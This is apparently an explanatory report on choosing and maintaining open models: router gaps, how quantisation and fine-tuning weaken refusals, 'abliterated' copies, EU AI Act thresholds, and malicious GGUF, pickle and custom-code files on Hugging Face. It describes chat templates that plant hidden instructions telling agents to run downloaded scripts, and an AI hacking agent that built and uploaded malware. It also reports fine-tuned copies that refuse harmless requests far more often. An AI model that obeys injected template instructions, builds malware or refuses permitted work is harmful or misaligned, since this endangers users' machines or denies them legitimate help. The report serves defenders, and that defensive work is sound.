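A perfect router would choose a model that answers correctly whenever the pool contains one. Researchers can compute its score only afterwards, from every model's recorded answers. *The Routing Plateau* reports that the best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 points below this score. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best routers were a few points above the best single model and roughly twenty points below the perfect router.

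Most of the gap comes from questions that few models can answer. In the nine-model benchmark of *The Routing Plateau*, 14% of the questions got a correct answer from at most three models, and these questions accounted for 65% of the gap. Routers mostly learn which models are good in general, so they tend to pick a strong model even when it's wrong and a weaker one is right. Lu, Zhang and colleagues trained eight routers with over ten times as much data and larger networks for reading the requests, but accuracy rose by only 1.24 points on average.

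Part of the gap may not be real. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) points out that chance inflates earlier estimates of the perfect router's score, just as it inflates the top score on a leaderboard. Suppose nine models each have an independent 10% chance of guessing a question right. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%, so the perfect router gets credit for 61% of such questions even though no model can reliably answer any of them.

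To check for luck, Lu, Zhang and colleagues ran each model ten times and counted it as correct only if most of its answers were. The perfect router's score fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, which left about 93% of the gap. Luck therefore explains little of the gap on that benchmark, and the pool does contain models that could answer many of these questions. It is hard to predict which one from the request alone. *The Routing Plateau* suggests letting routers read part of a model's answer before deciding, which would make them more like cascades.

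### What a pool costs to maintain

Every model in a pool needs testing. Li and colleagues spent $2,772 on API fees and about 1,000 GPU-hours to collect answers from 33 models on some 24,000 prompts. A firm with one task needs far fewer prompts, but it has to repeat the work whenever it adds a model. About 1.8 new models a day appeared on OpenRouter in 2026. Public test results are a poor substitute because, if contamination has inflated a cheap model's scores, a router trained on those scores would send the model requests it can't handle.

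Large pools of models aren't worth much extra effort. Li and colleagues found that each added model helped less than the one before, and that a few models chosen for high average accuracy did better than the same number chosen at random. Two or three well-tested models are probably enough for most projects.

Prices also change, so a router that weighs cost against accuracy has to be updated with each new price, and a cascade may need a new threshold. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded the prices of 421 paid models every day for 90 days up to 19 November and counted 732 changes, with a median size of 21%. Open models accounted for 97% of the changes, and three quarters of all the models didn't change price, so how often a system needs updating depends on which models it uses.

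Switching to a cheaper model partway through a long task can save little, because providers charge less for text a model has recently read. An AI agent sends its earlier instructions and results back to the model at every step, and on OpenRouter, fresh input costs nearly eight times as much as this cached input. If a router moves an agent's next step to a model with a tenth of the price, the new model has to read everything at the uncached rate, so the input for that step costs about 80% of what it would have cost with the old model. For agents, it is probably better to choose a model once per task than once per request.

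The acceptance score needs retesting whenever a model in the cascade changes, because the scoring program learned to judge the old model's answers. It also needs retesting when users start asking for different things. The developer can look for these problems by regularly having a person check a random sample of accepted answers. With 300 answers and a true accuracy of 95%, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a fall to 90% would usually show up in the first or second sample. Checking the requests sent to the expensive model would miss the fall, since the errors are in the answers that the cascade accepted from the cheap one.

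## Qwen and its derivatives: what changes when a model is compressed or fine-tuned

A compressed or fine-tuned copy of a model can be less accurate than the original, or answer dangerous requests that the original refused. Switching to one therefore calls for new tests, just as replacing a model in a cascade does. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is a good example because people make more derivatives of it than of any other. It had over 170,000 on the Hub by the fall 2026 report, according to 凤凰网.

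### Size, version, compression, uploader

Estimates of the number of Qwen derivatives vary a lot. In August 2026 Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that it had released more than 460 Qwen models and that other developers had made over 300,000 derivatives. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* gave Hugging Face's count that month as 151,448. Some of the difference may be copies on other sites or undeclared derivatives. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face found that people were adding 180 to 210 derivatives a day. At that rate, Hugging Face's count would reach about 175,000 by the end of November.

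Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes how Alibaba encouraged this by releasing Qwen in many sizes and for many tasks instead of concentrating on one flagship. Someone who has settled on Qwen therefore still has to choose a size, a fine-tuned version, a level of compression and an uploader.

Memory often settles the size. The Qwen3.8 generation includes a model with 27 billion weights and one with 2.4 trillion. The memory a model needs, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight:

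| Bits per weight | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-2.4T |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | 4.8 TB |
| 8 | 27 GB | 2.4 TB |
| 4 | 13.5 GB | 1.2 TB |

Running the model takes a few more gigabytes to store the conversation so far. A graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, about the most that a home computer usually has, can therefore hold the smaller model at 4 bits but not at 8. The larger model needs a rack of servers at any of these levels. The Hub lists 7.67 million downloads in 30 days for the smaller model and 27,000 for the larger one.

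Alibaba publishes its own 8-bit copy of the larger model, but for most models the compressed copies come from many different people. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, repositories that offer GGUF files, the usual format for home computers, grew by 464%, while those tied to Hugging Face's own loading software grew by about 16%.

### How quantisation changes the weights

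Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small number of levels. A 4-bit number can take 16 values and an 8-bit number 256. Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.8 to 0.7, a range of 1.5. With 16 levels, the gap between neighbouring levels is 1.5/15 = 0.1, so a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. With 256 levels, the gap is about 0.006, and the same weight changes by less than 0.003. The file stores the level number for each weight, plus the starting point and the gap for each group. With 128 weights per group, a common setting, these two values add a few per cent to the file size.

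Each rounding error is small, but the errors can add up because every answer depends on billions of weights. To limit this, some methods run a little sample text through the model and choose the roundings that change its internal calculations least. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used 4-bit formats, both do this. The choice of sample text can matter more than the number of bits, as it did in a test on medical questions.

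Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, compressed five models of 7 to 8 billion weights to 8 and 4 bits with GPTQ, using 128 samples of Wikipedia text. They then gave each copy 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, with four choices each:

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 59.6% | 58.9% |
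| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Med42-8B | 61.0% | 61.2% | 56.9% |
| BioMistral-7B | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| Meditron-7B | 27.7% | 27.7% | 27.7% |

The standard error of these scores is about 1.4 points. The 8-bit copies are indistinguishable from the originals, and only Med42 lost much at 4 bits.

Twagirayezu and Mitra put more weight on another exam, from India, on which BioMistral lost a fifth of its score at 4 bits. That result is less convincing because BioMistral got only 21.3% before compression and Llama got 17.8%, both below the 25% expected from guessing among four choices. Something was probably wrong with how the models gave their answers or how the test read them.

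Twagirayezu and Mitra made two 4-bit GPTQ copies of the same Llama model, one calibrated on Wikipedia samples and the other on 128 medical exam questions. The first scored 53.1% on the American medical exam and the second 26.9%, about what guessing would get. Qwen2.5-7B's score hardly changed when they made the same switch. A user who sees only "GPTQ, 4 bits" in a repository's name can't tell which samples the uploader used, so the compressed copy needs testing as well as the original model.

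### Refusals can fall while accuracy holds

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help poisoning someone. Twagirayezu and Mitra also sent each copy 450 harmful medical requests. Qwen2.5-7B refused 37.3% of them at 16 bits and 30.7% at 4 bits, a difference of about 30 requests, though its exam score had barely dropped. The drop in refusals is about twice its standard error if the two runs are treated as independent. Llama refused slightly more at 4 bits than at 16. Refusal rates at full precision ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across models, a larger difference than any effect of compression.

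That study used a keyword search to identify refusals, a method that can be badly wrong. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports that a pattern matcher and a language model judge differed by 65 points on the refusal rate of one compressed copy of Mistral-7B.

Kadadekar's study is the most direct test of whether a compressed model that still writes well also still refuses harmful requests. It covered 51 combinations of model and compression level, from six models with up to 7 billion weights, including two Qwen2.5 models. It measured quality mainly by how closely answers matched reference texts. In ten of the compressed copies, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points while quality held or nearly held, so a developer who checked only quality would have missed the drop. These ten are the copies whose quality fell by no more than 2 points (5 for one borderline case)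 and whose refusals fell by at least 10.

| Format | Approximate bits | Copies tested | Copies where quality held but refusals fell | Largest change in refusals, by the judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 2 | 16.4 points |
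| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

The first six formats are levels of GGUF. They barely changed the refusal rate down to 4 bits, while AWQ and GPTQ, also at 4 bits, sometimes sharply reduced it. One reason may be that Q4_K_M keeps some layers at higher precision. The refusal rate fell most in the smallest models. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights lost 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell 12 points in the 2-bit format, while its quality score rose slightly.

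Kadadekar looked for an easily measured warning sign inside the models. The neurons that react most differently to harmful and harmless requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but this didn't predict which copies would stop refusing. The wording of the refusals was a better guide. A model that usually opens its refusals with the same phrase tends to do so less often as its refusals fail, and a score built from such changes flagged all ten copies. Kadadekar tuned the score on the same 51 combinations, so nobody knows yet how well it would work on others.

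Compression doesn't always weaken refusals. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes strengthened them, and the effect did not grow steadily as the number of bits fell. Larger models may also be less affected. Twagirayezu and Mitra cite a study in which models with 65 to 72 billion weights kept their accuracy on medical tasks after quantisation, but the study didn't measure refusals. Qwen3.8-27B falls between the sizes in these studies, so its users have little published evidence about how compression affects it.

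### Why harmless training data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals too, even when the training data contains nothing harmful, as Qi and colleagues showed in 2023. *HyperSafe* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model answered under 5% of harmful requests before light fine-tuning on harmless data and over 40% afterward.

Fine-tuning most likely weakens a model's refusals because the training that taught it to refuse changed it less deeply than one might expect. A developer first trains a model to continue text of every kind, and only later teaches it to refuse. Much of this later training affects only the first few words of an answer, because a model that has started with "I can't help" will nearly always go on to refuse, and one that has started with "Sure" will nearly always comply. Ordinary fine-tuning data consists of questions with helpful answers, so every example makes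 a helpful opening more likely, and none rewards refusing.

Suppose a model begins its response with a refusal for 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, and fine-tuning divides the odds of a refusal by 12 for both. For harmful requests, the odds fall from 9:1 to 9:12, so the refusal rate drops to 43%. For harmless requests, the rate drops from 1% to less than 0.1%. A developer who tests only the target task would see a slightly more helpful model.

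Real fine-tuning doesn't shift every request equally, and researchers have offered other explanations, which may all be partly true. One is that refusals depend on a fairly small set of weights, which training on anything else can disturb. Another is that fine-tuning weakens refusals more when the new data resembles the data that taught the model to refuse.

In *SafeTune* (2026), fine-tuning a Llama model with 3 billion weights on 8,000 patient-doctor conversations cut its refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 87.0% to 57.5%, and on another from 96.0% to 81.5%. Its score on medical exam questions fell from 52.5% to 50.6%. The model also began to answer questions about making illegal drugs, which were unrelated to the medical fine-tuning.

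### Later studies find losses, gains and bad measurements

Studies since 2025 confirm that refusals can weaken, but not every study finds this. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models, two of them from Qwen3, on five harmless datasets. They tried four settings for each pairing of model and dataset, and trained for five passes through the data. After each pass, they sent the model 1,840 harmful requests and used another model, Llama Guard, to label the answers safe or unsafe.

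Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two training passes and then less common. After the last pass, the two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as before, and Qwen3-4B, which started out rather unsafe, had improved. Only the smallest model, a Llama with 1 billion weights, was worse on average. A developer who stops early to save money could therefore end up with a less safe model than one who keeps training.

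Some of the measured harm came from errors by the judge, Llama Guard. Two of the datasets taught the models to answer with one letter or one word, and some models then answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. On a dataset of ordinary instructions, where the answers made sense, it still disagreed with a second judge that checked only whether the model had complied. A published figure for lost safety is hard to interpret without knowing what the judge counted.

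Those experiments used fine-tuned models that the researchers had made themselves. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that strangers had uploaded to the Hub. They started with about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models and used a language model to find those with informative model cards. From these they picked a varied set by hand, and tested derivatives of two of the bases, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. The tests used prompts from 15 public benchmarks, with three language models voting on each answer. The results for Qwen, in points gained or lost against the base, were:

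| Derivative | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing help with cyberattacks | Answering harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| hh_harmful | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |
| Average | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |

On average, these four models refused harmful requests about as often as the base model, but one model's refusal rate fell by 13 points and Qwen3-1.7B-FC's rose by 18. All four refused harmless requests much more often than the base did. Qwen3-1.7B-FC had the largest increase there too, which suggests that it had mostly become more reluctant to answer anything. A test that used only harmful requests would have missed this and ranked it first for safety.

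The Llama derivatives lost an average of 4.9 points on harmful requests, but that figure includes Meta's original text-continuing model, which had never learned to refuse. The other seven lost about 3.1 points on average. The whole Llama group also lost an average of 9.5 points on knowledge and reasoning. Only 12 models went into these two averages, all very small and better documented than most of the Hub, so the averages are a poor guide to any other derivative. The variation between individual models is more useful to know, and Han and Takahashi found that neither the task nor the safety notes on a model's card predicted the results.

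*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. UltraMedical was safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), which studied lightweight fine-tuning methods, also found that fine-tuning did not consistently make models safer or less safe. The method and the base model affected safety much more than the training settings did.

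Safety after fine-tuning may also depend on who runs the training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), copies of OpenAI's closed GPT-4o-mini became safer on average after harmless fine-tuning, unlike the open models studied. OpenAI ran the training on its own servers, and its log recorded a safety evaluation before the model was released to the customer. Anyone who fine-tunes an open model has to arrange such a check themselves, and people who download the result usually can't tell whether it was done.

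### Copies with the refusals removed on purpose

Some uploaders try to remove a model's refusals by changing its weights. This can work because a small part of a model's internal workings can determine whether it refuses, as Arditi and colleagues found in 2024. In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on the Hub, about one in 450, had tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

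Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is less clear whether the policy covers a model that has merely stopped refusing requests. In early October Hugging Face took down a copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. The uploader's other copies stayed up, including one of GLM-5.3 whose name didn't mention cyberattacks. Another developer's version, described as built for offensive cybersecurity, also stayed up. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference.

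The word "designed" causes much of this trouble. Two copies of a model can have the same abilities but different descriptions, and a policy about design will tend to catch the one with the more honest label, so an uploader can evade the policy by choosing a blander name. A rule based on abilities would be harder to evade, but Hugging Face would have to test thousands of models, and the rule would also remove copies that people use for harmless purposes.

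Critics mainly object to the scale. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks offering finished copies to everyone is a different matter. The capability of open models makes this more serious. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once its restrictions had been removed.

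Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, replies that the result is just "an answering machine" and that most uses of it needn't be malicious. He calls the safeguards censorship. He has a point, since models do refuse harmless questions, as the Qwen derivatives above did. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn. Woodward's argument seems stronger than Weidmann's for the most capable models, because a criminal who lacks the skill to modify a model can still download one that has already been modified. It is weaker for small models that provide little information beyond what a search engine would find.

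For an ordinary user, the main risk is picking an "abliterated" copy by accident, since many are also quantised and appear in the same searches. Some have also contained malware, which is a separate problem. The label isn't a reliable measure of behaviour. Among the Llama derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested, the "abliterated" one lost only 1.9 points on harmful requests, while an ordinary fine-tuned copy lost 14.2.

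### Who answers for a modified model in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. The Act left it unclear whether someone who fine-tunes Qwen also becomes a provider, and the European Commission settled this in guidelines published in July 2025.

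According to the law firm Freshfields, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission assumes that it does when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives this threshold and says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

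If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. Fine-tuning a model with 27 billion weights on 10 million tokens therefore takes about

6 × 27 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations,

which is about 20,000 times below the lower threshold of 3.3 × 10²². Reaching it would take some 200 billion tokens. Almost nobody who uploads a Qwen derivative will come close.

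The compute test is easy to apply but measures risk poorly. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing and would fall far below the threshold, while heavy training to improve a model's Finnish could exceed it. The broader wording about systemic risk might allow the Commission to argue otherwise in a serious case, but the FAQ gives little sign that the Commission intends to.

The 2026 amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, doesn't seem to have changed the threshold. The main changes in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) are later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited uses, a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and more enforcement power for the EU's AI Office. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after their original publication. This may be a mistake, but a company near the threshold should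 check for a revised version.

The threshold only determines who has the duties of a model provider. A firm that builds a modified model into a medical device or a hiring tool can have other duties under the Act, however little computing it used. It must also follow the model's original licence.

### Which results carry over from the base model

How much of the base model's test record still applies depends on what the uploader did to it:

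| Copy | What the base model's results still show | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | Accuracy and refusals, to within two or three points in most tests | A short check that the copy works properly |
| GGUF at 5 or 6 bits | Refusals, to within about three points in small models | Accuracy on the target task |
| 4 bits or fewer | A rough idea of accuracy | Accuracy and refusals, for the exact file |
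| Fine-tuned | Which copies are worth trying | Accuracy, refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones |
| Refusals removed | Which copies are worth trying | Everything the use depends on, with the assumption that it will answer anything |

Suppose the firm with twelve kinds of defect fine-tunes Qwen3.8-27B, which can read images, to describe faults in its photographs. It then compresses the model to 4 bits to fit a 24-gigabyte card. Alibaba's published scores don't reflect the effects of either step, and a test run before compression would miss whatever compression changed. The firm should test the final file on the software that will run it.

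The firm's tests should depend on who will use the model. If the model only writes fault descriptions for the firm's inspectors, its refusals hardly matter, and the private set of photographs is enough. If customers can type questions to it, the firm also needs two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless but easily mistaken for harmful. It should send both sets to the original model as well, because the published refusal rate probably comes from different prompts and a different judge.

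These tests needn't be large. If the original refuses 90% of harmful requests and the copy refuses 80%, testing each on 200 requests gives a standard error of about 3.5 points for the difference, which is small enough to detect the drop about four times in five. A person should also read a few dozen of the answers, since both keyword searches and judge models have misclassified nonsense and evasive answers.

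## Malicious model files: the November 2026 scan of the Hub

Testing a copied model means running it, and some files on the Hub can harm the computer that runs them. On 26 November 2026 the security researcher Düzgün, of the Malspark project, scanned all 3,273,389 public models on the Hub for such files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) reports that five repositories were malicious and had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day.

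All five contained GGUF files, and all had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. They came from two accounts:

| Account | Repositories | Downloads by 27 November | Harmful content | What triggered it | What still had to happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | A Windows trojan (a program that gives an attacker control of the computer) at the end of the model file | Any question, from 26 November | The user runs a command that the model prints |
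| timdedid | 3 | 482 | A hidden instruction to AI agents | "What is" in the user's message | An agent that can run commands obeys |

### Why nothing seemed wrong

A GGUF file starts with a header and a table that gives the position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. Popular programs for running models at home, such as llama.cpp and LM Studio, read the parts of the file listed in the table and ignore everything else. Mir2k could therefore add an 11.47-megabyte Windows program after the last block without changing the model's answers or causing a warning. A model with 9 billion weights takes about 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so the program would make such a file only a quarter of a per cent longer.

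A defender can find the extra bytes by comparing the file's length with the position where its last block ends. If the weights start at byte 2,000,000 and the last block ends 4,500,000,000 bytes later, the file should be 4,502,000,000 bytes long. If it is 4,513,470,000 bytes long, it contains 11.47 megabytes that no loader will read.

Those bytes do nothing by themselves. The trigger was in the chat template, a small program stored in the same file. Before each reply, the template turns the conversation into the text that the model reads, and it can add text that never appears in the chat window. Mir2k's template added an instruction to start every answer with a one-line command for PowerShell, a Windows command line. Running that command would copy the trojan out of the model file and start it.

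Mir2k uploaded the models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates on 26 November, so anyone who inspected a template before then would have found nothing wrong. Copies made before the replacement contain the trojan but not the trigger, as Cornelißen pointed out in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026).

The timdedid repositories were three copies of one small Qwen3 model under different names, one of which suggested the much newer Qwen3.8. If an agent had PowerShell access, their template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody knows what it did.

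Mir2k's trojan steals passwords saved in the browser, records keystrokes and the webcam, and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). It also marks its process as critical to Windows, so ending the process crashes the computer. Cornelißen advises users who suspect an infection to disconnect the machine from the network, avoid ending the process, and change their passwords from a different device.

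The "2400+ Victims" in Düzgün's title is misleading because it counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün notes in the article. The Hub counts each GGUF file separately, and a Mir2k download did harm only if someone on Windows also ran the printed command. The number of infections is unknown but probably much lower. However, downloads were rising quickly. The five repositories had 1,502 at the time of the scan and 926 more a day later, mostly from Mir2k's two models, according to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026).

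Later events support the report, although Local Model Watch, a Japanese site about models for home use, labelled it unconfirmed because it rested on one blog post. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. Another copy was still available that day on Ollama, a separate model library, where it had 173 downloads. Cornelißen matched the copy's checksum to that of a malicious file in Düzgün's report.

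### Pickle files, which can run code while they load

The five GGUF models could do harm only if a person or an agent ran a command. An older format is more dangerous because loading the file can run code.

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file, and PyTorch has long used it for weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Some instructions call a function by name, which legitimate files need for tasks such as arranging a list of numbers into a table of the right shape. An attacker can instead name a function that runs an operating-system command. The command then executes as the file loads, before the user runs the model. The security firm Rapid7 found attackers using PyTorch files on Hugging Face this way to install remote-access trojans.

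The main defence is PyTorch's weights-only loading, which permits only the functions needed to rebuild weights. It has been the default since version 2.6, released in January 2025, but it doesn't protect people who use older versions or turn it off. Kellas, Christou and colleagues (2025) found in *PickleBall* that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, and that restrictive loaders of this kind rejected 15% of those. Someone who needs a rejected model has to permit the extra functions, turn the protection off or find another copy.

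Safetensors avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions. Each file lists the names, shapes and positions of its tensors, followed by their values. The loader rejects a file if the listed tensors don't fill it exactly, so Mir2k could not have hidden a program at the end of one.

However, safetensors protects only the weights file. The same repository can include a configuration file, a chat template and Python code, and any of them can be malicious. The format also does not prevent harmful behaviour stored in the weights.

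### Custom code, and flaws in Hugging Face's libraries

Hugging Face's Transformers library contains the code for common architectures. A developer with a new architecture can put its Python code in the model's repository and name it in the configuration file. Loading the model then runs that code with the same access as the user's own programs. Transformers runs this code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option.

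This defence is limited because a model that needs the option won't load without it, and checking several files of unfamiliar Python takes time and skill. In autumn 2026 an attacker exploited this with 31 repositories, mostly posing as small test versions of Qwen2 (Antipov, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, 2026). The firm Pluto Security uncovered them and counted over 32,000 downloads. The most popular, with 28,412 downloads, contained no model. Its code installed a cryptocurrency miner disguised as a Linux system process, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

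The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, or around 16 cents per download, which suggests that most downloads led to little mining. Pluto Security saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in. Hugging Face removed the first group of accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days.

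Refusing custom code didn't always protect users in 2026, because Hugging Face's own libraries had flaws. In Transformers, a malicious configuration file could run code during an ordinary load even with custom code turned off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). Tarre (2026) reports in *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* that the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x.

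*Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes several flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators. They all arose because the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another. In one case, the check and the load used separate requests about 0.3 seconds apart, so a repository that changed in between could pass the check and still deliver malicious code. In another, the library skipped the check when loading a model already saved on disk. The security firm Zafran reported the first flaws on 19 March. Hugging Face fixed them on 1 May in version 0.38.0, which checks when the code loads.

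A library setting is therefore useful, but it is no substitute for running unfamiliar models on a machine without passwords or customer data. Keeping the libraries up to date also matters, since an organisation that followed the official advice with an old version was still exposed.

A fake Llama model on the Hub from 24 November combined several of these methods. It would steal passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded it, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). It contained malicious custom code, two malicious pickle files and a chat template designed to run code. The security firm JFrog concluded that ARTEX, an AI hacking agent running on GPT-5.4, had built and uploaded the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and sent its own access key and database password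 to the Hub.

PyTorch's weights-only loading would have blocked the two pickle files, and Transformers would have blocked the template. Neither protection would have helped a user who agreed to run the custom code. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

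### Two kinds of malicious chat template

One danger of a chat template is that it can run code on the user's machine if the software executes it without restrictions. JFrog reports that llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp, had this problem until version 0.2.72. Most current software runs templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment without access to the rest of the machine, but ThreatRoundup warns that some model servers still don't.

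A template can also add text to the conversation, as in the five repositories from the scan. A sandbox can't prevent this because templates normally add text. Pillar Security, a firm that studies attacks on AI systems, described such templates in July 2025. With Fujitsu researchers, it later tested them on 18 models and four programs for running models.

The best defence is to use a template from the model's original developer instead of the one in the downloaded file, which both llama.cpp and Ollama allow. The user has to find the right template, though. Reading the one on the Hub's page isn't a reliable check, because Pillar Security found that an attacker can make the page display a clean template when the download contains a different one.

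Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage if a bad template gets through. The timdedid instruction could work only if the model followed it and was running in an agent that could run commands, so it could do nothing in a chat program that only displays text. A developer who gives an agent such access should require approval for each command or run the agent on a machine that holds nothing valuable.

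### How much the scanners catch

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with several tools and shows the results on each repository's page. Antivirus software compares files with known malware. Pickle scanners list the functions a file would call and look for dangerous ones. Neither method needs to run the model.

Scanners miss malicious files for several reasons:

- They don't cover every file. According to Cornelißen, Hugging Face's documentation limits the virus scan to files under 2 gigabytes, which leaves out most language models with billions of weights.
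- They may not recognise the format. heise's *Hugging Face: Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform* describes two malicious pickle files that two scanners passed, while a third apparently didn't identify them as pickles.
- They may look for the wrong thing. Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners found nothing in the cryptocurrency miners because they searched for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the miner was ordinary Python code.
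- They may be too slow. In March 2026 a malicious pickle posing as a Qwen2 model had been online for three days, with 108 downloads, and every scanner had either passed it or not yet finished, according to halaali198 (2026), in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*.

A user could have spotted the March file by its size alone. It was 10.2 kilobytes, and even a language model with half a billion weights takes about a gigabyte at 16 bits per weight.

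Pickle scanners have also performed poorly in research. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 22 ways that common machine-learning software loads pickle files, and existing scanners missed 19 of them. Kellas and colleagues found that the scanners they tested missed some models already known to be malicious.

Their own tool, PickleBall, reads the source code of the library a model was made for, works out which functions a harmless model needs, and blocks all others while the file loads. It therefore doesn't have to list everything dangerous. In tests it blocked every malicious model and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. An attacker could still try to do harm using only the permitted functions, but that is much harder.

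Scanners also raise many false alarms. Protect AI had examined more than four million models by May 2026 and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, or about 1.3%, according to The Next Web (2026). Most of the flagged models are probably not malware, since a harmless pickle can call an unusual function for a good reason.

When malicious models are rare, a scanner's false alarms can outnumber its real ones. Suppose one model in 10,000 is malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of the malicious models but also flags 1% of the rest. Among 3.27 million models, it would catch about 294 of the 327 malicious ones and flag about 32,700 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A user who ignores flags because most are wrong would also ignore the 294 correct ones. A clean result would reduce the risk that a model is malicious from one in 10,000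 to about one in 100,000.

### How rare malicious models are

Five repositories in 3.27 million is a very low rate, but it greatly understates the risk for some users. The answer depends on what one counts:

| Count | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 malicious repositories | 3,273,389 public models | 1 in 655,000 |
| The same 5 | 226,310 repositories with GGUF files | 1 in 45,000 |
| 24 malicious templates, in another audit | 185,000 GGUF models | 1 in 7,700 |
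| The same 5 | About 6,500 models tagged as uncensored or similar (July) | 1 in 1,300 |

The 24 templates come from *Canary*, a separate audit of GGUF models. It may have counted several files from one repository or included test samples by security researchers, which Düzgün removed by hand. Its figure is still a good reason not to treat five as a complete count.

The last row is a rough estimate because the 6,500 models were counted four months before the scan. It still matters to anyone who downloads uncensored models, since users don't pick repositories at random. Someone who tries 200 models a year has about a 0.4% chance of encountering at least one malicious repository if the rate is one in 45,000, and about a 14% chance if it is one in 1,300.

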